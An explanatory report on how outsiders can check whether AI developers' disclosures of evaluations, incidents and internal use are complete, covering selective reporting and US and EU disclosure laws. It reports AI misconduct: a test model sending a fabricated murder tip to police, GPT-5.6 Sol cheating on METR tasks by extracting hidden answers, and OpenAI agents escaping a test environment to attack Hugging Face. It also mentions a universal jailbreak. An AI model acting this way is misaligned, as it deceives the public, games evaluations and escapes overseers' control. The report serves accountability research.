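# Verifying the completeness of what AI developers say they have evaluated

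## What AI developers disclose and to whom

AI developers publish accounts of how they test their models, what goes wrong with those models and how their own staff use them. Regulators, researchers, customers and courts rely on these accounts because the companies keep the underlying records on their own systems. An outsider can often check whether a statement in such an account is true, but it is much harder to find out whether the company has left something out. A disclosure is complete if it leaves out nothing within its stated scope. Completeness matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a few US states now require them by law to disclose some of this material.

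### Evaluations, incidents and internal deployments

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of its Mythos system's hacking ability. The model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, some for under $50 a run, according to the summary in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

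An incident is an event in which a model does harm or does something its developer did not intend. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by sending it to random websites to complete tasks. The model submitted an invented eyewitness account through the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. The police made the matter public on 9 October and criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it (*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, The Straits Times, 2026).

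Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the public can use that model. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that California's law covers internal deployment because it carries its own risks, including that a model gets around the company's internal oversight.

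Most public test results appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. These documents are long and differ from one another. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards with their supporting pages, totaling about 476,000 words. Some cards reported dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful, and companies that used the same benchmark often ran it under different settings.

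A safety framework sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other hazardous industries. Frameworks contain promises rather than results, but they still help an outsider look for gaps. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that many state when and how often the company must run its evaluations. If a company promises to test before every release, a test record should exist for each one.

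In a risk report, a developer draws on its tests and safeguards to argue how much danger its models pose. Some companies also publish threat intelligence reports about misuse they have disrupted. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes Anthropic's September 2026 edition, which covered a surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards.

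The public never sees the last kind of document, the confidential filing. California's emergency services office runs a portal, described by Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, through which developers report critical safety incidents and send periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An incident report can be very short. The statutory text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack lists a date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, but legislators removed that provision, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The bill text posted by the law firm Sidley also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so citizens cannot request them.

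### What completeness means

A hypothetical developer runs 40 tests on a new model and accurately reports the results of 12 in its system card. Whether the card is complete depends on its stated scope, and readers outside the company cannot tell from the card alone whether it is complete.

Completeness can be measured only against a defined scope (the kinds of item the disclosure covers), period (the dates it covers) and population (all items of those kinds in that period). If P is the population and D is the set of disclosed items, the disclosure is complete when D contains every member of P. Its recall is the share of the population that it includes, |D ∩ P| / |P|, so a complete disclosure has a recall of 1. If the card's scope is "every test we ran on this model", the invented developer's recall is 12/40, or 30%. An outsider can count the 12 disclosed tests, but the total of 40 is known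 here only because the example is invented.

The same 12 results can be complete under another description. The card might claim to cover "all tests of help with biological weapons, on the released version, between the end of training and launch". If exactly 12 of the 40 fit that description, nothing is missing, and the other 28 may have concerned coding or earlier versions of the model. If 15 fit, three are missing. A card headed "selected results" is complete by definition, but that completeness is worthless because the developer has promised nothing that an omission could break.

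How complete a disclosure is depends on the unit being counted. If a developer ran each of its 40 tests under five settings, a model card reporting one run of each test would cover all of the tests but only 40 of the 200 runs. A claim to have disclosed "everything" is therefore incomplete until the company specifies what kind of items it covers, over what period, and how they were counted.

Accuracy concerns only whether the published statements about the items in D are true. Transparency concerns how much of each item outsiders can see and whether they can use it. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from a group of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose, method, model version, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It also recommends withholding some information, such as questions about weapons, working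 methods for defeating safeguards, and test items that would leak into the training data of later models. Withholding these makes a developer's disclosure less transparent but no less complete, provided the developer reports that the test took place and what the result was. Conversely, our invented company could be very transparent about the 12 tests it disclosed, publishing their code and data, without mentioning the other 28.

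*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that companies' average openness score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and newly included companies. Even a perfect score would not show that a company had disclosed every test it ran.

Whether a developer ran the right tests is a separate question from whether it disclosed the tests it ran. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how far a model helps people do harm, on the flagship models they graded. A company that ran no such trial and reports none has disclosed completely but tested too little. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from incomplete disclosure, because a missing result could mean either that nobody ran the test or that nobody published the result. For example, one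 reviewer complained of "gaping holes" in the risk assessment of the developer xAI, including no data on whether its models can do AI research. The institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

### Why an omission is harder to find than an error

Outsiders can sometimes check a published result by running a similar test. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If a second laboratory puts similar questions to the same model and the model scores 60%, the laboratory has grounds to doubt the original figure. Such a check may not be possible if the questions are secret or only the developer's staff can use the model, but outsiders still know which claim they would need to check.

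Outsiders cannot replicate a result that the developer has omitted. They could rerun all 12 of the invented developer's published tests, confirm every result, and still learn nothing about the remaining 28. If they ran a thirteenth test, they would learn something about the model, but not whether the developer had already run that test and withheld an unfavorable result. The developer could reduce this doubt by stating how many tests it ran in total, though outsiders would have to take that number on trust.

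Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email for the false police tip went to a spam folder, and that neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip until the company found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. If Anthropic had published a list in August of every incident in its tests, the list would have been incomplete without anyone being dishonest, whereas a list of every incident *known to the company* would have been complete. An omission is therefore not by itself evidence of concealment, and a developer needs to search its own records before it can make a promise of completeness that it can keep.

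### Who can see what

Members of the public, including journalists and most academics, see what the developer publishes, what leaks, and what whistleblowers disclose. They can test a released model but not one that only the developer's staff use, and they have no right to see the records behind a system card.

Regulators may see more than the public does. Under the approach behind California's law, which has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a state might do this. Governments can also get early access to models. OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities before the public release in July 2026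 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). However, the White House has chosen not to publish its framework for evaluating such models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). A regulator that receives only a summary has the same problem as the public, because it sees only what the company chose to include.

Outside assessors are people or organizations, independent of the developer, that test its models or examine its records. They see only what their agreement with the developer allows. The type of work matters for completeness because testing produces new results, whereas examining records lets an assessor look for old results that the developer never published. Most outside work so far has been testing, and it is often only partly independent. The Future of Life Institute notes, for example, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their external testers.

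More record-checking may be coming. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that two of three bills before Congress would rely on independent verification organisations, and the third would place government evaluators inside the companies.

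Of these parties, someone in a lawsuit with the developer has the strongest power to obtain information. In discovery, the stage of a civil case when each side must hand over evidence the other requests, they can demand internal records that the company never meant to release. Discovery is available only once there is a suit, and it covers only evidence relevant to that suit. An insurer cannot compel disclosure and learns only what the company tells it. But it can question the company before agreeing to cover it, charge more or refuse coverage if the answers lack detail, and in many cases contest a later claim if the answers were false.

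### Disclosure in late 2026

The most recent broad comparison of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. It covers nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, and seven experts assigned the grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Information sharing is one of the six graded areas. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), allows a comparison over about seven months.

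| Company | Information sharing, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Meta | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D |
| xAI | C | D |
| DeepSeek | C- | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | D- |

Six of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in the later one. The small changes mean little, because the panel gained a member and reviewers decide for themselves how to weigh the indicators. xAI's drop is more likely to reflect a real change, because for the first time it did not return the institute's survey. Five of the nine companies returned the survey and five have published a safety framework, but they are not the same five. xAI has a framework but did not return the survey, and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned it without having a framework.

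None of these grades measures completeness. The ten indicators under information sharing include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it has signed various voluntary codes, and how it lobbies on AI laws. One covers the reporting of serious incidents. None measures what share of its tests or incidents a company has made public, and it is hard to see how the institute could have done so. The reviewers found that almost no company obtains genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to internal use. The institute writes that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot independently verify their claims, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

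## How reported evaluations can be selective

A developer can give a misleading picture of a model using only accurate numbers, because it decides which runs to count, which version to test, how hard to push the model and what to publish. Selective reporting means withholding results because of what they show. Outsiders can seldom prove that motive, and most of the real cases below show only how much such choices can matter.

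### Dropping a run

Suppose a developer gives a model ten runs, or attempts, at a test of planning a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the model succeeds in three. If the developer dismisses two of the successful runs as flukes and leaves them out, it can report a success rate of one in eight, or 12.5%, instead of three in ten, or 30%.

Deciding which runs to count can be hard even for a tester who isn't trying to make the model look good. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had this difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted the cheating runs as failures,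 which is its normal rule; 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it discarded them; and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Publishing only one would not have been false, but it would have left out that the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. It says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

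### Testing many versions and reporting the best

Every test score contains some luck, and a developer that tests many versions of a model can publish the luckiest. Suppose N versions are equally good, and each measured score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that all N noise terms fall below x standard deviations is Φ(x)^N, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the highest score follows from that:

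expected best score = true score + c(N) × σ, where c(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the normal density, and the integral runs over all values of x.

| Versions tested (N) | Expected gain of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If every version of a model has a true score of 1,200 and the random error in each measured score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among 10 versions will average about 1,215, and the highest among 27 about 1,220. A score that each version has a 5% chance of reaching by luck has about a 75% chance of appearing at least once among 27 versions. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer may prefer a low score, and the lowest of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations below the true score. These effects are smaller if the versions tend to be lucky or unlucky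 together, for example because they all answer the same few questions.

The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns these votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combines records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers found that providers could test several unreleased variants at once under anonymous labels and publish the score of only one. In contests they collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the site's separate vision leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers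 work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, but had no access to their scores. The count therefore shows that Meta could have selected its best result, but not how much it gained. The paper estimates the possible gain with a simulation and a live trial. Its simulation figures are inconsistent, since one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. In the live trial, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

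LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of noise, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could use it. By its count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

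LMArena is right about the simulation, because the simulated gain is proportional to σ and so depends on the value chosen. It is also right that the 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary noise, but choosing the highest-scoring variant turns such noise into an inflated score. The copies' confidence intervals of about 21 points either way imply a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the highest scorer among 27 equally good variants would average about 22 points above its true score. More votes reduce the noise, and votes cast after release remove the bias because they played no part in choosing the variant.

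Fresh votes do not remove a gain that comes from real differences between variants, and such differences may explain part of the 38-point gap in the second trial. LMArena considers that gain a benefit, since the site is helping providers find their best model. That seems fair as far as voters' preferences go, but the public still can't tell how many variants a provider tried. Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three at a time. The site, now called Arena, had adopted neither proposal in its April 2026 policy. It marks scores from pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in, but it still gives the results of anonymous tests only to the provider. The provider may also withdraw a model partway through testing.

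### Reporting results only with safeguards on, or only off

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that block such requests. Testing a model without these safeguards measures how much harm it could do if someone got around them, while testing it with them measures how well they work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, found that companies rarely reported both. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic reported tests of a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5, without saying how often that version refused, and gave no results with safeguards on. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta publicly described its chemical, biological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, which did not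 make clear whether safeguards were on.

The researchers then tried to measure both capability and compliance for four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost always answered. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests like those an attacker might make, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

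| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A reader who saw only the middle column would think GPT-4o and o1 equally risky. With only the last column, the same reader would put o1 level with Gemini 1.5 Pro and miss how much more o1 knew about dangerous chemistry, which would matter if its safeguards failed. The numbers are rough, because each answer to the 39 requests moves the compliance rate by more than two points, and multiple-choice questions are a weak measure of the ability to make a weapon. The researchers' later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), describes their cut-offs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance as arbitrary. All four models are long out of date, but the study still shows why readers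 need both columns.

### Testing an earlier checkpoint

Developers often start testing before training ends, so some results in a system card may describe an unreleased checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at some stage of its training). When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, readers noticed that the card showed it doing worse than its preview version on many tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, quotes an OpenAI employee explaining that some benchmarks "were not run on the release version". The mismatch made o1 look worse, which suggests carelessness more than spin.

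A developer can avoid confusion by stating which version of the model each result comes from. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports that red teaming (attempts by testers to make the model misbehave) and two persuasion tests used a near-final checkpoint, while everything else used the final model. It adds that OpenAI judged the earlier results to still hold.

Safeguards can also change between testing and launch. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026 and took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so its independent finding applies to safeguards that OpenAI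 has since changed.

Sometimes the tested model differs from the released one. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena that it had customised to please human voters. The site's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and they promised to tighten their policies (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

### Weak elicitation and changed measures

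Elicitation is a tester's effort to draw out what a model can do, for example by writing better prompts, supplying tools or allowing more attempts. A developer could test a model's hacking ability without letting it run any code, and then truthfully report that it failed. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that the leading companies underestimate their models in this way and share too little for outsiders to tell by how much. A related post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, criticises Anthropic for not discussing METR's results, which differed from its own, and for reporting one task with only four trials. A model that succeeds half the time would still fail all four trials one time in 16.

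The choice of measure can matter as much as the effort. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@10 is the share it solves at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, pass@1 is 20% and pass@10 is about 89%. The same post notes that Anthropic used pass@1 on a coding benchmark after earlier planning to use pass@10 for this kind of test, but adds that a reasonable person at Anthropic defends the choice. Which measure is right depends on whether a real user could retry and recognise a working answer.

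Developers also have to replace tests that have become too easy for their models. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether the model could automate research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic had good reason to stop using the old tests, but outsiders can't rerun a staff survey.

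### Narrowing the scope or not running the test

A company can stop reporting on a whole category of risk. OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, from January 2025, included tests of how persuasive the model was. A few months later, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first under a revised safety framework, which tracked three categories (biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and no longer tracked persuasion. Readers of the later card learn less about persuasion, though OpenAI made the change openly, and a company may sensibly drop a category that it no longer thinks could lead to catastrophe.

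A developer may also skip a test, sometimes because it would rather not know the result. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without a system card of its own. Mahajan (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, objected because it was probably the best model available at the time. The missing card leaves open whether OpenAI tested the Pro version separately.

### Which forms leave traces

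| Form of selection | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|
| Dropped run | Fewer runs than the stated method calls for |
| Best of many versions | Anonymous variants on a shared test site, or a score that falls on fresh data |
| Safeguards only on, or only off | A report that covers one condition or names neither |
| Earlier checkpoint | Version labels, or scores that the released model does not reproduce |
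| Weak elicitation | Outsiders get more out of the same model |
| Changed measure | A different measure in an earlier card or plan |
| Narrowed scope | A category that earlier cards covered and this one lacks |
| Test not run | A promise in the company's safety framework with no result to match |

Dropped runs and unreported versions are the hardest to spot. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants only because Meta tested them on a public website. If Meta had tested the same 27 variants privately, outsiders would have seen one score and not known that the other 26 variants existed.

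Comparing reports can reveal selective reporting only if they contain enough detail, and many don't. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports against the 23 criteria in a reporting standard called STREAM. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest counts for any test in the reports on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 were 5 of 19 and 11 of 23. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for describing their access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining how the developer chose and paid them. Without the access details, a reader can't tell whether a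 model's low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

### Precedents in other industries

Companies in older industries have also controlled what the public learned about their products' risks. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to sort such practices into four types:

- **Information generation:** influencing what research takes place and how. Weak elicitation and skipped tests belong here.
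- **Information visibility:** controlling who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside. Dropped runs and unpublished versions are examples.
- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how far people trust the evidence and how they interpret it.
- **Information acknowledgment:** avoiding or limiting recognition that a risk exists.

The drug industry offers the closest parallel to an incomplete system card. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had run at least five studies of the antidepressant Paxil in children and teenagers and published only one. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to post summaries of its trials. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the US Environmental Protection Agency's claims that it had failed to report what it knew about the risks of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. Tobacco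 companies did more than withhold information. A US federal judge found in 2006 that they had spent decades publicly disputing health risks that they understood internally.

These cases show that companies with money at stake have hidden evidence. AI developers also have money at stake, but the cases are not evidence that any of them has done the same. The details of all three cases came out largely because government agencies or litigants obtained internal documents, and few outsiders have yet had that kind of access to an AI company.

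### Innocent reasons for leaving results out

Many runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a server crash or a bug in the test software that makes a task impossible. A careful tester drops these runs because counting them as failures would understate what the model can do. But dropping runs can bias the results if the tester decides which ones to drop after seeing the scores, and looks harder for bugs behind the unwelcome scores.

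New tests are often flawed. They may have wrong answer keys, or instructions so unclear that a capable model fails. A company that published every early trial would make its reliable results harder to find among the unreliable ones, and might alarm or reassure people for no good reason.

When details are too dangerous to publish, Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies at least disclose whether a model crossed a set threshold and give the full results to a government body. They also acknowledge that making a version without safeguards for testing creates a model that others may want to steal.

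A developer can also have a principled reason to report what a model knows but not how often it refuses. If the model plainly lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, the developer can argue that this alone makes it safe to release. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still matters for planning, because the next model may have the knowledge.

A developer with good reasons to withhold results can still account for every test. The hypothetical developer with 40 tests could write that it published 12, discarded 20 because the software was faulty and withheld 8 because the details were dangerous. This would reveal little, though a competitor might learn something about the developer's priorities. Readers would have more reason to believe the account if the developer had registered its tests and its rules for discarding them before it saw any results.

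## Legal duties to disclose and incidents that surfaced late

AI developers choose much of what they disclose, but four laws set a minimum. In the European Union, the AI Act's safety duties have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. The state laws require summaries of certain risk assessments and reports of certain incidents, but not a list of every test a developer ran.

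### California's SB 53

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI had publicly passed the computing threshold as of late January 2026, and only OpenAI also met the revenue threshold. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't be sure who else the law covers.

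A large developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish these summaries in a system card.

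Large developers must send the emergency services office confidential summaries of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

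SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement is not protected. The ban on misleading statements could cover some selective reporting. For example, the hypothetical developer with 40 tests might break the law if it published 12 reassuring results and called them representative. A case against it would be much harder to make if it published those results without making any claim about the other 28.

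SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redaction, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. It has no general requirement to keep test logs or the results of discarded runs.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

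### New York and Illinois

Both states followed California's template and shortened the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that both set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also bans materially false or misleading statements, with a good-faith exception.

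Lawyers disagree on the New York law's threshold for catastrophic harm. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, put it at 100 people, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the law's definition virtually identical to California's, which uses 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's account is more likely to be current because it describes the law after legislators overhauled it in 2026.

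Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the only one of the three state laws that requires an independent audit. Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year to check their compliance and internal controls, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must describe each departure from the law, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. How well these audits will catch omissions depends on which records the auditor can examine.

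An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, these include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious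 harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the provider becomes aware of the event. Reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

Article 101 of the Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. A separate article sets a lower maximum, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for the same fault in replies to national authorities.

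California's penalty clause does not mention incomplete information. The EU wording is stronger, but it applies only to answers to the Commission's questions, so a provider cannot be fined under this wording for leaving out a test the Commission never asked about.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines August 2026 |
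| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cyber breach; 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### How a lawful report can be incomplete

Under SB 53, only four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
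- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The first three categories require actual harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legislators narrowed an earlier version by limiting some categories to events that "actually result in harm". A developer could therefore repeatedly lose control of a model, report none of it and still comply, as long as nobody was hurt and there was no deception of the kind covered by the fourth category.

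In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. There is no public sign that it injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 probably did not require a report unless the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. The EU's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the attack better.

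Another gap is that the quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. SB 53 limits this gap by requiring a large developer to explain in its framework how it assesses internal-use risk, and to follow that framework. But the company decides how often and how thoroughly to assess, so one that commits to a single assessment a year could have nothing to summarise in three of the four quarters.

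SB 53 lists ten topics for a framework but does not prescribe any tests, so developers also have discretion over what their public summaries must cover. If the hypothetical developer's framework called for 12 of its 40 tests, the law would require it to summarise those 12 assessments of catastrophic risk but not the other 28. The developer could also change the framework, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

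Models that a company uses only internally are mostly absent from public reports. The duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to third parties, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. Incident reports can stay incomplete because a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but need not. From 2027, the emergency services office will send the legislature and governor an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. This may provide the first official count, though only of reported incidents that fit the definition.

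### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A company can break rules it wrote for itself, and because the rules are public, outsiders can check whether anything they require is missing. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, did this with OpenAI in September 2026. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies are writing the standards others judge them by, and that those standards are largely inadequate.

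Midas's first complaint under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, and Midas argued that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework required those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. However, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

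The September complaint concerned risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second document to meet its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had promised to assess each new model in all four categories and give it a tier from one to three in each. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. Midas alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

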